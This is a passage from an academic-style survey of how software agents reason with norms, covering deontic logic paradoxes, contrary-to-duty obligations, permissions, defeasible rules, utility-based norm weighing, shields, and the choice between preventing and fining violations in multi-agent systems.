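The ranking in N-2APL is ordinal, so it orders goals and sanctions without measuring how far apart they are. Alechina and colleagues interpret it strictly, so that avoiding a higher-ranked sanction is always better than avoiding any number of lower-ranked ones.

Without this assumption, the agent could not decide quickly. Suppose that the reviewer has six hours left, enough for either one conference review or two workshop reviews, and that avoiding the sanctions is worth 10 for the conference and 6 for each workshop. An agent that started with the most valuable plan would choose the conference review and gain 10, although the two workshop reviews together are worth 12. To be sure of finding the best selection, the agent has to consider combinations of plans. The number of combinations doubles with each added plan and exceeds a billion for 30 plans.

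When all the deadlines are the same, this is the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag of limited size. The general scheduling problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Under the strict ranking, two workshop reviews can never outweigh one conference review, so the agent can work down its list from the top without ever having to drop a choice in favour of several lower-ranked ones. The running time of the N-2APL algorithm grows only with the square of the number of plans.

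Even then, the agent has to settle for less than the best schedule. Alechina and colleagues describe three plans of equal rank, one of which is incompatible with each of the other two. The best schedule contains the two compatible plans, but an agent that considers the incompatible plan first will keep it and drop the other two. They consider this rational because the agent gave up nothing that ranked higher than what it kept.

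N-2APL also cannot express a prohibition that expires at a set time, such as a ban on publishing data before Friday. Alechina and colleagues prove that allowing such deadlines would make scheduling intractable again, even for an agent that only has to meet their weaker standard.

The strict ranking is a strong assumption, made for the sake of speed. Alechina and colleagues introduce it by remarking that one may be unable to say whether a late review for a major conference is as bad as two late reviews for workshops. Yet under their ranking, the conference review matters more than any number of workshop reviews. Such absolute priority may be right for a family emergency, but few reviewers would submit two hundred workshop reviews late to protect their reputation with one conference.

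### Scoring each version of a plan

In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues argue that earlier designs restricted agents more than the norms required. By their account, an early version of NoA replaced an agent's goals with the fulfilment of norms. Another system, which Meneguzzi had helped to build, suppressed plans that would violate a norm, but each norm had to apply either to one very specific instance of a plan or to every instance. If only some instances were harmful, the designer had to list them one by one or prohibit the harmless ones too.

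Their alternative, Nu-BDI, keeps every version of a plan available and scores each one. Their example is a program that supports a rescue team in a flood. When the water in a high-risk area reaches a medium level, the program has a plan to isolate the area, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. The areas are numbered 1 to 5, and area 1 is flooding. One norm prohibits the team from evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another obliges it to send emergency services from a nearby area, which for area 1 means area 2, 3 or 4.

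The plan requires the area that sends help to have a higher number than the area that receives the evacuees, which leaves six versions of the plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues score each version by adding one point for each norm it fulfills and subtracting one for each norm it violates.

| Evacuate to | Send help from | Prohibition on unsafe areas | Obligation to send help from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
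| Area 2 | Area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

Only one version of the plan complies with both norms. A system that suppressed the whole plan because most versions broke a norm would also have discarded the compliant version.

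Area 2 is safe when the plan begins and becomes unsafe only when the team isolates area 1, so the prohibition on evacuating to area 2 comes into force after the plan's first step. The agent could not have found these results by checking its norms only at the outset. Nu-BDI instead simulates each version action by action and updates the norms in force after every step. The simulation assumes that each action succeeds and has exactly its intended effects, so the scores don't account for the possibility that people refuse to leave area 1.

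Norms are only part of the full score, which Meneguzzi and colleagues define as

utility(p) = base(p) + f × w_f − v × w_v.

The base is the value of achieving the plan's goal, f is the number of norms the plan fulfils, v is the number it violates, and w_f and w_v are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The agent carries out the plan with the highest utility, so it will break a norm if the goal is valuable enough and no better plan is available. A designer can use the same formula to build an agent that never chooses a plan that foreseeably breaks a norm, by setting the base and w_f to zero and discarding every plan with negative utility. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that such an agent could not override a norm even when that was the only way to achieve its goal.

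Nu-BDI can add numbers together and avoid the difficulty that Alechina and colleagues identified because it solves a smaller problem. It picks one plan in response to one event, so it only has to compare the available versions and take the best, rather than work out which combination of plans fits into the time before several deadlines.

The formula requires norms and goals to have values on the same scale. In the simple form above, it also gives every violation the same weight. In the research contract, each service breaks exactly one prohibition and achieves the same goal, so the two plans would score the same, and the agent would be as ready to publish the company's data as to overspend. A designer could avoid this by giving each norm its own weight.

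Rewarding fulfilment (w_f above zero) also means that an agent gains from taking on duties just to discharge them. For example, an agent that borrows a library book and returns it on time is rewarded for fulfilling an obligation it would not have had if it had never borrowed the book.

The objection that prompted Nu-BDI is sound for designs that delete plans, but it has less force against the labelling version of NoA, which judges each possible action separately and removes none of them. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) make a related criticism, that NoA agents have no goals of their own that could conflict with norms, and so always comply. But NoA agents do not always comply. The institute's agent has no compliant service available, and Kollingbaum and colleagues say that their agents can act against their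 norms. The criticism does identify a real gap, because *Norm Refinement* offers no measure for weighing a norm against something the agent merely wants. In the research contract, the task reaches the agent as an obligation, so the conflict is between norms throughout.

### A price for each violation

Shams and colleagues supply such a measure by giving every goal a value and every norm a penalty. The utility of a plan is

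Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n),

where the first sum adds the values of all the goals that plan π achieves, and the second adds the penalties for all the norms it violates. There is no reward for compliance, so an agent gains nothing by taking on needless duties. The agent also has no library of ready-made plans. A solver, which is a program that searches for every solution to a set of logical conditions, generates the plans from a description of the available actions, including how long each one takes.

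Their example is an agent that helps to organise the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25, and setting up a camp for survivors is worth 18. A norm prohibits building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the agent to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10. The solver finds three plans:

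- The agent runs the hospital and breaks no norm, for a utility of 25.
- It achieves both goals but violates the prohibition on building twice, for a utility of 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- It achieves both goals without a violation, for a utility of 43.

The agent picks the plan worth 43. If that plan were unavailable, it would prefer a plan with two violations and a camp, worth 33, to one with no violations and no camp, worth 25. It would then give up the camp only if the penalty for each violation exceeded 9.

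Because the solver generates whole plans, it can achieve two contradictory goals one after the other. Shams and colleagues count a goal as achieved if its conditions all hold at the same time at any point in the plan. This makes sense for a camp that has to be built once, but less sense for a hospital, which has to keep running. An agent could provide medics, medicine and water for an instant, collect the 25 points, and then cut off the water.

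In the research contract, suppose that delivering the analysis is worth 30, disclosing the data carries a penalty of 50 and overspending carries a penalty of 10. The free service then has a utility of 30 − 50 = −20 and the commercial one 30 − 10 = 20, so the agent buys the commercial service. Unlike an agent with the simple form of Nu-BDI, it can distinguish between the two violations.

If overspending cost 35, however, the commercial service would have a utility of −5 and the free one would still have −20. Shams and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal, so the agent cannot choose to do nothing. It would choose the commercial service and overspend, even though by its own figures this is worse than failing to deliver. A designer could prevent this by telling the agent to act only when the utility is above zero.

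Adding up values also means that enough small goals can outweigh any norm. In the earthquake example, the two goals are worth 43 together, so the agent would never break a norm with a penalty of 44 if it had a plan that broke no norms. If the designer added a third goal worth 20, the agent might break that norm to achieve all three. N-2APL avoids this because no number of lower-ranked goals can outweigh a higher-ranked sanction. With numerical penalties, a designer who wants a norm to always outweigh the agent's goals has to revise its penalty whenever those goals change.

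An agent can lose utility even when it complies with the norms. *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an earlier system that scored plans in a similar way. Its agent gains utility by complying with a norm, and loses utility by violating one or by using a permission. In the paper's example, an agent has permission to build a refugee camp further away than the rules normally allow. Using the permission breaks no norm, but the agent may lose some trust. The research institute could be in the same position if it persuaded the company to pay for the commercial service. Its agent would then comply with the contract, but the company might hesitate to hire the institute again.

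A single total is also a poor explanation. If the institute's director asks why the agent spent the money, it helps little to say that one plan scored 20 and the other −20 without giving the norms and penalties behind those scores. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* therefore proposes replacing numerical utilities with structured arguments for and against each plan, so that the people who work with or debug an agent can understand its choices.

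## Which rules are lost when prohibited actions are simply removed?

An agent can rank violations or assign penalties to them only if it can still break its norms. A filter removes that possibility by turning a norm into a limit on what the agent can do. Shea-Blymyer points out in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (2021) that if a car stops at the stop sign in every possible future, nothing it could do would violate the rule.

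If a filter makes violations impossible, rules about how to make up for a violation have no use. A filter also doesn't distinguish an action that someone has expressly permitted from one that nobody has thought about, and it provides no good way to resolve a conflict between two rules. For many other rules, removing the prohibited actions makes no practical difference. For example, "The tank never overflows" works equally well as an order and as a description of everything the tank can do.

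Philosophers encountered all of these problems in deontic logic before anyone built a shield. Standard deontic logic fails on several of the same rules as a filter does, for a related reason.

### Standard deontic logic

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace the field to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. He noticed that obligation, permission and prohibition relate to one another much as necessity, possibility and impossibility do. Standard deontic logic, the system that grew out of this idea, adds one operator to ordinary logic. Oφ means "it ought to be that φ", where φ is any statement. Two definitions supply permission and prohibition:

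Pφ = ¬O¬φ, and Fφ = O¬φ.

The sign ¬ means "not". So φ is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it, and forbidden if there is one.

Two axioms do most of the work. The first, K, lets obligations pass through conditionals: if it ought to be that φ leads to ψ, and φ ought to be, then ψ ought to be. The second, D, is Oφ → Pφ, which means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Given the definition of P, this is the same as

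¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ),

so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Axiom D therefore excludes conflicting obligations. The system leaves out the principle that whatever is necessary is true, because what ought to happen often does not.

Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds. Every world has at least one ideal alternative, where all of the original world's norms are met, and Oφ is true in a world if φ holds in all its ideal alternatives. The logic thus divides worlds into acceptable ones and the rest, much as a filter divides actions, and obligations depend only on the acceptable worlds.

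### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that this system cannot handle:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation is

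Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g.

The first two formulas give Ot by axiom K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours. The last two give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both, so the set is contradictory.

Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction but makes one of the four sentences redundant. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fourth, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false condition is always true. By the same reasoning, if Jones goes, he ought to set fire to the neighbours' house. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first, because Jones goes in every ideal world and so any statement about what happens if he does not go is true there. O(¬g → t), the opposite of what Chisholm wrote, follows for the same reason.

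Giving up axiom D does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that Jones would still be obliged both to tell and not to tell. A single conflict of this kind also makes everything obligatory, because Ot and O¬t together give O(t ∧ ¬t), and a contradiction implies any statement.

Another problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, would remain. If you promise to help a friend on Friday and break the promise, you ought to apologise on Saturday. The logic combines the two duties into one, so that you ought to both keep your promise and apologise for breaking it.

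### Rules for what to do after a violation

Chisholm's third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that applies because another norm has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise, and if you do not return your library books on time, you must pay a fine. People need such rules because they sometimes neglect their duties, and it matters what they do next.

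The office agent's company might have one as well. Its first rule prohibits putting customer data on a public link. Its second requires that if customer data is on a public link, the agent must take the link down at once. In temporal logic, these could be

G(¬public) and G(public → X removed).

If a shield guarantees the first rule, the second has no effect. The data is never public, so it is trivially true that the agent removes it whenever it is public. The designer could replace "removed" with "advertised on the home page" and the algorithm would compute the same shield. Chisholm's third sentence is redundant in the same way when the logic considers only worlds in which Jones goes.

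The second rule matters once the data becomes public anyway, for example because a colleague creates the link or the program that recognises customer data misses a hidden column. G(¬public) is then permanently false, whether the agent takes the link down or leaves it up. The agent is outside the winning region, so the shield has no safe action to offer it, and the designer's default policy takes over. If that policy is to do nothing until a manager replies, the link stays up in the meantime.

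*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example of such a rule, in which an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order next. To check a contrary-to-duty obligation like this, the researchers look at the states in which the first duty has been violated and test whether the second holds from there. In one experiment, they forced the agent to make the wrong move so that they could examine the result. Constructing a shield also starts from the states that break the rule, but only to work out how to avoid them.

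Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that learning agents can handle these obligations if they incur a penalty for each violation, because the penalty discourages violations but leaves them possible.

### Two kinds of permission

In standard deontic logic, Pφ means only that there is no obligation to avoid φ. This absence of a prohibition is called weak permission. A strong permission explicitly makes an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law, in which drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Without this permission, turning right would be a violation because it counts as proceeding.

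A list of allowed actions records only weak permission, meaning that an action is not prohibited. At a red light with a clear road, the list might contain turning right, because a permission overrides a prohibition, and switching on the wipers, because no rule mentions it. The list does not show this difference, and the agent does not need to know it as long as the rules stay the same.

The difference between an action that was expressly approved and one that nobody considered matters when someone adds a rule. Suppose the office agent may send customer data through the auditor's portal, which the company's lawyers have approved for this purpose, and through a chat program, which nobody has considered. The company then prohibits sending customer data to outside services. The new rule should remove the chat program, but the portal might stay, and somebody has to decide whether the lawyers'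 approval still holds. A designer who has only the list of allowed actions can't tell that this decision is needed, because the list doesn't show which actions were approved.

Weak permission also differs from everyday permission in how it handles "or". *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a child who may eat an apple. In standard deontic logic, the child is then also permitted to eat an apple or drink alcohol, because at least one of the two is allowed. But when a parent says "you may have an apple or a banana", the child can choose either.

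Shi also shows that an explicit permission can be ambiguous. A city permits a factory to dump any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish are not killed. More than 100 grams a day in total kills them, and another factory upstream may dump up to 60. The first factory's limit is 40 grams if the permission covers only amounts that guarantee the fish survive, but 100 if it covers any amount that leaves them a chance. A shield designed for the worst case would enforce the 40-gram limit, even if the city meant 100.

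### When every action breaks a rule

In a norm conflict, an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses an example that goes back to Plato. A parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency and needs to go to hospital. Most people would say that she should take the child to hospital and break her promise, but in standard deontic logic the two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory.

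A filter with the same two rules has the opposite problem, because it prohibits every action. Going to dinner abandons the child, and going to hospital breaks the promise. With no action left, the filter falls back on its default policy. If the default is to stay at home, the agent breaks both rules.

A shield that looks ahead would try to prevent the conflict. If an emergency can happen on any evening, it can force the parent to break a rule once she has promised to come to dinner, so the shield would stop her from ever making the promise. If she had already promised at the start, she would begin in a losing state, and no shield could guarantee both rules.

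Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver generates the consistent solutions to a set of logical rules and picks the best. They express each obligation as a weak constraint, which a solution can violate for a penalty, and give each one a level and a weight. The solver first minimizes violations at the highest level, then at the next level, and so on. The obligation to help the child is at level 3 and the dinner obligation at level 2, so the only optimal solution is to go to the hospital, though missing the dinner still adds a penalty.

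Levels work like the strict ranking in N-2APL, where no number of minor violations can outweigh a major one. Within a level, weights add up, as the penalties of Shams and colleagues do. For example, three minor obligations with a weight of 1 each can match one obligation with a weight of 3. A designer can therefore put the child's emergency above any number of dinners, while still letting enough phone calls outweigh one dinner.

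A filter can use such a ranking too. Neufeld describes a *normative supervisor*, which monitors a learning agent and removes the actions that break its norms. When no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates and leaves the agent only the least bad. Hatschka and colleagues likewise used their solver as a shield for an agent playing a version of Pac-Man with added ethical rules. Both filters avoid leaving the agent with no action because they contain a reasoner that treats norms as breakable.

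### Marking a violation

Logicians have proposed many repairs to standard deontic logic, and several of them suggest what an agent needs besides a list of allowed actions. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger defined obligation in terms of necessity and violation:

Oφ = □(¬φ → v).

Here □ means "necessarily" and v means "a norm has been violated". So φ is obligatory if its failure necessarily involves a violation. Shi gives an equivalent version, in which φ is obligatory if it necessarily holds whenever all normative demands are met.

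In terms of the formula, a filter makes v impossible. Every obligatory φ is then necessarily true, and the obligation to stop at the sign becomes a fact about where the car can go. If v is possible, other rules can refer to a violation as a condition.

But Anderson's definition does not solve Chisholm's problem. McNamara and Prakken describe it as another formulation of standard deontic logic, so the four sentences still contradict each other. It also uses the same v for all violations, so once Jones stays at home, v is true whether or not he misleads his neighbours by telling them he is coming. A designer could give each norm its own marker, which would serve the same purpose as the labels in NoA, but an agent would still need a way to compare sets of broken norms.

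### Ranking outcomes by how ideal they are

A conditional obligation, written O(φ/ψ), means that φ ought to hold given ψ. On a common interpretation, it is true if φ holds in the best of the worlds where ψ holds, even if those worlds are far from ideal. Chisholm's third sentence becomes O(¬t/¬g), which means that in the best of the worlds where Jones does not go, he does not say that he will.

This requires more than two grades of world. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, compute the grades from the rules. One of their examples is a household robot that ought not to touch a valuable vase, but ought to be gentle if it has to move the vase. Standard deontic logic gets this wrong because moving the vase gently implies moving it, so an obligation to move it gently becomes an obligation to move it, which contradicts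 the rule against touching it.

Claßen and Delgrande's method starts with both rules and looks for any whose condition can arise only if the agent breaks some rule in the set. The rule about gentleness qualifies because the robot can move the vase only by breaking the rule against touching it. The method keeps such rules for the next round and drops the others, so the second round contains only the rule about gentleness and the third contains nothing. An outcome's rank is the number of the first round, counting from zero, in which it complies with every remaining rule. Leaving the vase alone has rank 0, moving it gently has rank 1, and moving it roughly has rank 2, so a robot that has to move the vase still has a reason to move it gently.

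Applied to Chisholm's example, with the telling before the helping, the method produces these ranks:

| Does Jones tell them? | Does he help? | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 |

If Jones is not going to help, keeping quiet is better than announcing a visit, as the third sentence requires. The ranking contains no contradiction, and the third sentence is no longer redundant. But the first two rules drop out in the same round, so breaking either is equally bad in the ranking. Unannounced help therefore ranks no better than no help, though few neighbours would agree.

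Claßen and Delgrande compare whole plans by adding up the ranks along each plan, and show how to turn the total into a number that an ordinary planning program can minimise. They assume that nothing can undo a bad act, so the total never goes down. An apology therefore cannot lower an agent's total, although failing to apologise can raise it.

The method treats exceptions as if they were contrary-to-duty obligations. In another of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, one ought not to eat with one's hands, but one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. Eating pizza by hand should be acceptable and have rank 0, but the method gives it rank 1, which implies that one ought not to eat pizza at all. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this problem and attribute it to the kind of conditional reasoning they borrowed, which was originally meant for working out what is normal.

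### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions directly. In this logic, a rule's conclusion can hold by default and give way when there is evidence against it. Neufeld describes three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule normally leads to its conclusion, unless something defeats it. A defeater cannot establish anything itself, but can stop a defeasible rule from reaching its conclusion. In simplified form, the rules for the red light are

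red ⇒ ¬proceed, and (red ∧ turning right ∧ safe) ⇝ proceed.

A defeasible rule prohibits proceeding at a red light, and a defeater expresses the strong permission to turn right when the road is clear. In that case, the defeater blocks the prohibition but doesn't oblige the car to turn. If the road is not clear, the defeater doesn't apply and the prohibition stands.

Further rules define the terms. For instance, moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. If two defeasible rules conflict, a ranking called a superiority relation determines which takes precedence, so an obligation to make way for an ambulance could override the obligation to wait at the light. The time needed to compute all the conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

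Shea-Blymyer reports an objection to this approach. If rules can defeat one another, it may become impossible to tell whether an agent has violated a norm or had permission to ignore it. In a well-known example of this problem, a holiday cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence.

The rule about the sea is an exception, so a seaside owner with a fence has done nothing wrong and can paint it any colour. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so an inland owner with a white fence has still broken the rule against fences, though less badly than one with a brown fence. If a programmer wrote the rule about white fences as "there may be a fence if it is white", the inland owner with a white fence would have broken no rule. Hatschka and colleagues therefore encode an exception as switching off the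 original constraint, and a contrary-to-duty obligation as adding another constraint that applies once the agent has violated the original. The objection is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but it does not show that a defeasible system has to treat them as the same.

### Norms that change as people state new ones

In the cases so far, someone wrote all the rules before the agent started to act. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) considers an assistant that receives its rules in conversation. A user named Karli tells it, "Do not share my medical records." Later she marries and says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she is taking.

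The assistant keeps both statements and the time of each. When the husband asks about Karli's prescriptions, it looks for a permission that covers the request and finds the second statement. It then checks whether a prohibition overrides that permission. A prohibition does so if it came later and covers everything the permission covers, or if it covers this request but only part of what the permission covers. The prohibition on sharing medical records meets neither condition, because it came earlier and covers all of her prescriptions, so the assistant answers. If the husband asks about a diagnosis, no permission applies and the assistant refuses.

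The order of the statements matters. If Karli had given her husband access first and then told the assistant not to share her medical records, the prohibition would have cancelled the permission, which may or may not be what she meant. Legal systems and software agents often prefer the more specific of two conflicting rules, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority, as Olson notes in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025). With the order reversed, the first two principles give different answers. Olson and colleagues go by recency, and they accept that the assistant's inference about Karli's wishes is only an estimate.

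The system also needs a default for requests that no statement covers. Olson and colleagues treat sensitive actions, such as sharing medical records, as prohibited until someone permits them. They suggest allowing harmless actions, such as walking or sitting, until someone prohibits them, which amounts to weak permission.

An implementation called SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues in which one user stated a preference and some privacy rules and another user then asked about the preference. The dialogues covered every type of conflict in the theory but only one kind of action, and the researchers had decided which answers were right. The result shows that the program follows its own rules for resolving conflicts. A test with real users would be needed to find out whether those rules match what people mean when they change their minds.

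SocialBot uses its norms as a filter. It first chooses a plan, then carries it out only if the plan is permissible. Obligations therefore lose most of their effect. If Karli says that SocialBot must share her health conditions with her children, it treats this as permission. It will answer if the children ask, but it will never tell them unprompted.

### Writing the exceptions into the filter

A defender of filters could reply that none of this machinery is necessary for exceptions, because the designer can write them into the rule. The rule for the red light would be

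G(red → (¬proceed ∨ (turning right ∧ safe))),

which means that whenever the light is red, the car either does not proceed or is turning right safely. A shield can enforce this as easily as any other safety rule.

The reply is correct if the designer knows the exceptions in advance, the filter can observe the conditions they depend on, and the rules rarely change. Traffic lights and many rules for machinery meet these requirements reasonably well. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main drawback of shielding to be its need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when, and each exception adds to that model. For a handful of exceptions, the guarantee may be well worth the effort.

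The designer's work grows as exceptions accumulate, because exceptions can interact. There are 10 pairs to check for conflicts with 5 exceptions, and 190 with 20. If the exceptions depend on ten independent true-or-false conditions, a single formula has to give the right result in all 1,024 combinations. Neufeld warns that people make mistakes when they translate complex norms into temporal logic by hand, and that the logic may have no natural way to express such norms.

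Changing a filter also takes a lot of work. Karli's two statements would become "never share medical records, except prescriptions with her husband". If she then tells the assistant not to upset her husband, somebody has to rewrite the exception and compute the filter again. Olson argues that systems which edit their rules like this end up with long chains of edits that are hard to maintain. Under the defeasible approach, the assistant adds the new statement to the old ones and resolves any conflict when a question comes up.

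The difficulty remains because the program, rather than the designer, now has to check for conflicts, and it can do so only if it knows, for example, that a prescription is part of a medical record. For learning agents, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) describes defeasible deontic logic as a natural way to express norms, but considers integrating it efficiently an open problem.

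Contrary-to-duty obligations cannot be handled this way at all. Suppose the company rewrote its two rules as "no public links for customer data, except links that the agent takes down within an hour". The filter would then allow the office agent to publish the data for 59 minutes whenever that was convenient. But the company wanted the agent never to publish the data, and to limit the damage if the data became public anyway.

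A designer can do this with a second filter that takes over after a violation and enforces the duty to remove the link. This is sensible with only one or two norms, especially if violations come mainly from other people's mistakes. But different violations call for different responses, and an agent may have broken several norms at once. With ten norms, there are 1,023 combinations in which at least one is broken. Many of these will need no special treatment, but the system still has to track which norms have been broken to know which filter to use.

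## How do designers of multi-agent systems choose between preventing violations and punishing them?

Designers of multi-agent systems often cannot build a filter or labels into the agents' programs, because the agents belong to other people. An online auction house, for example, does not write the software that bids for its customers. These designers control only the environment and its rules, so they have to choose between regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and enforcement, which responds to violations afterwards.

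### Gates and inspectors

Dastani and colleagues also use their train station example to compare gates with fines. A gate that opens only for a valid ticket keeps people without one off the platform. Without a gate, anyone can walk in, and the railway fines the people it catches without a ticket.

Ticket gates slow down every traveller, including those who have paid. Dastani and colleagues leave gates out of the basic version of their railway example because checking people one by one would cause queues. Inspectors can check just a few travellers, but the railway has to pay the inspectors and loses the fares of any non-paying travellers they miss.

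Gates and inspectors also fail differently. If a gate's ticket reader breaks, a traveller with a valid ticket misses the train. An inspector who misreads a ticket causes less harm, because the traveller still makes the journey and can ask for the fine back. But travellers without tickets go unpunished if the inspectors miss them. Gates stop these travellers unless they climb over, and a railway that relies on gates alone cannot deal with those who do.

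Often the designer has no choice, as with the cheque that a bank's software cannot stop. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum argue in *Norms in Multiagent Systems* that a system can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it fully controls the agent. Otherwise, the designer has to define violations and respond to them.

### What the system has to observe

To enforce a norm, a system must observe violations. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues divide enforcement in software into detecting that a norm applies, detecting that an agent has violated it, and handling the violation. Detection is harder for some norms than for others, which they illustrate with examples from auctions, organ transplants and a Dutch police register.

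Some checks take almost no extra work. If only users with full access rights may appoint other users, the platform can look up those rights, which it has to store anyway. Other checks become fast once the designer adds a record. Suppose every buyer must make at least one bid before leaving an auction house. Searching the logs of every round each time a buyer leaves would be slow, but the platform could instead record whether each buyer has bid.

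When a check takes too long to run every time, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest running it at night, when the system is idle, or on a random sample, as airports do with passengers. This works only for punishing violations, which can be done later, because preventing them requires the result of the check before each action is allowed.

Software cannot do some checks. It cannot tell whether the information about a suspect in a police register is correct, so a person with other sources has to decide. It also cannot detect a secret message between two auctioneers, so a designer can only look for something observable that tends to accompany such messages, such as an odd pattern of sales.

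Deadlines need separate treatment because a missed deadline is the absence of an action, so no event triggers a check. One norm in the paper by Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues gives a hospital six hours after the extraction of a heart to assign it to a recipient. They propose a clock in the platform that signals when a deadline passes, so that the enforcing agents don't have to check every second. They also want each violation to have a plan that includes both sanctions and measures to return the system to an acceptable state. A fine might make the hospital faster next time, but there may be no measure that repairs the violation, because the heart may no longer be usable.

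### Deleting a move or changing its payoff

Grossi and colleagues use game theory to describe prevention and punishment as changes to the same game. They draw the game as a tree. At each fork, one player chooses a move, and each path ends in an outcome with a payoff for every player. A mark on some outcomes shows that a player has violated a norm.

Regimentation deletes the moves that lead to a violation, while enforcement leaves every move in place and changes the payoffs so that at least one lawful outcome is better for the agent than any violation. A designer can do this with fines, rewards for compliance, or both.

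Suppose a train journey is worth 10 euros to a traveller and a ticket costs 3. The traveller gains 7 euros by buying a ticket, 10 by riding without one, and 0 by staying at home. With no gate and no fine, the traveller rides without a ticket. A gate removes that option, and buying a ticket is better than staying at home.

Now replace the gate with a second player, an inspector who checks the traveller on the train and either issues a fine or does not. As in the game that Grossi and colleagues describe, the inspector earns 1 for following the rules and 0 for breaking them. The rules are to fine travellers without tickets and nobody else. With a fine of 5, the payoffs are as follows, with the traveller's first:

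| | Inspector issues a fine | Inspector issues no fine |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller has no ticket | 5, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Traveller has a ticket | 2, 0 | 7, 1 |

In each row, the inspector does better by following the rules. A traveller who expects this buys a ticket, because buying one yields 7 and riding without one yields 5. The outcome is the same as with the gate.

If the fine is 2, riding without a ticket is still worth 8 after the traveller pays it, so the traveller skips the ticket even though the inspector catches every violation. To deter this, the fine has to be more than 3, the price of the ticket. If the inspector checks only one traveller in ten, the fine has to be more than 30.

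Very large fines cause another problem. Grossi and colleagues point out that after a severe sanction, an agent may have no reason to avoid further violations. If the fine for riding without a ticket takes everything a traveller owns, the railway cannot use another fine to deter them from damaging the seats.

Even a fine of the right size has the same effect as a gate only when the traveller can buy a ticket. Suppose a thief has taken the traveller's wallet and the last train is about to leave. A gate would keep the traveller at the station, with a payoff of 0. With a fine of 5, which the railway can collect later, the traveller boards and still gains 5. The flexibility of enforcement helps in this case. But a traveller who still has a wallet and is merely late can also board and pay the fine to avoid stopping at the ticket machine, which the railway may not have meant to allow.

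### Who makes the inspector comply?

The fine of 5 works only because the railway rewards the inspector for correct decisions. An inspector who earned a fixed wage and disliked arguing with passengers would fine nobody. Riding without a ticket would then be worth 10, and a larger fine would change nothing.

Suppose instead that the railway pays a bonus for every fine, justified or not. The inspector then fines everyone. A traveller with a ticket ends up with 2 and one without ends up with 5, so buying a ticket no longer makes sense. More generally, Grossi and colleagues argue that norms stop motivating agents if the system sanctions them without reason.

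An inspector therefore also needs norms that somebody has to implement. The railway could appoint a supervisor to fine careless inspectors, but the supervisor would need norms too. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this continues without end unless, at some level, the system either regiments every norm or applies every sanction automatically. They also mention an earlier proposal by Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, in which enforcers control one another. That proposal assumes that the enforcers do not cooperate, but two inspectors who share a shift might well agree to overlook each other's mistakes.

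Software designers can avoid the problem of supervising inspectors if the system observes every action and applies the sanction automatically, as the station program of Dastani and colleagues does.

### A norm that no gate can enforce exactly

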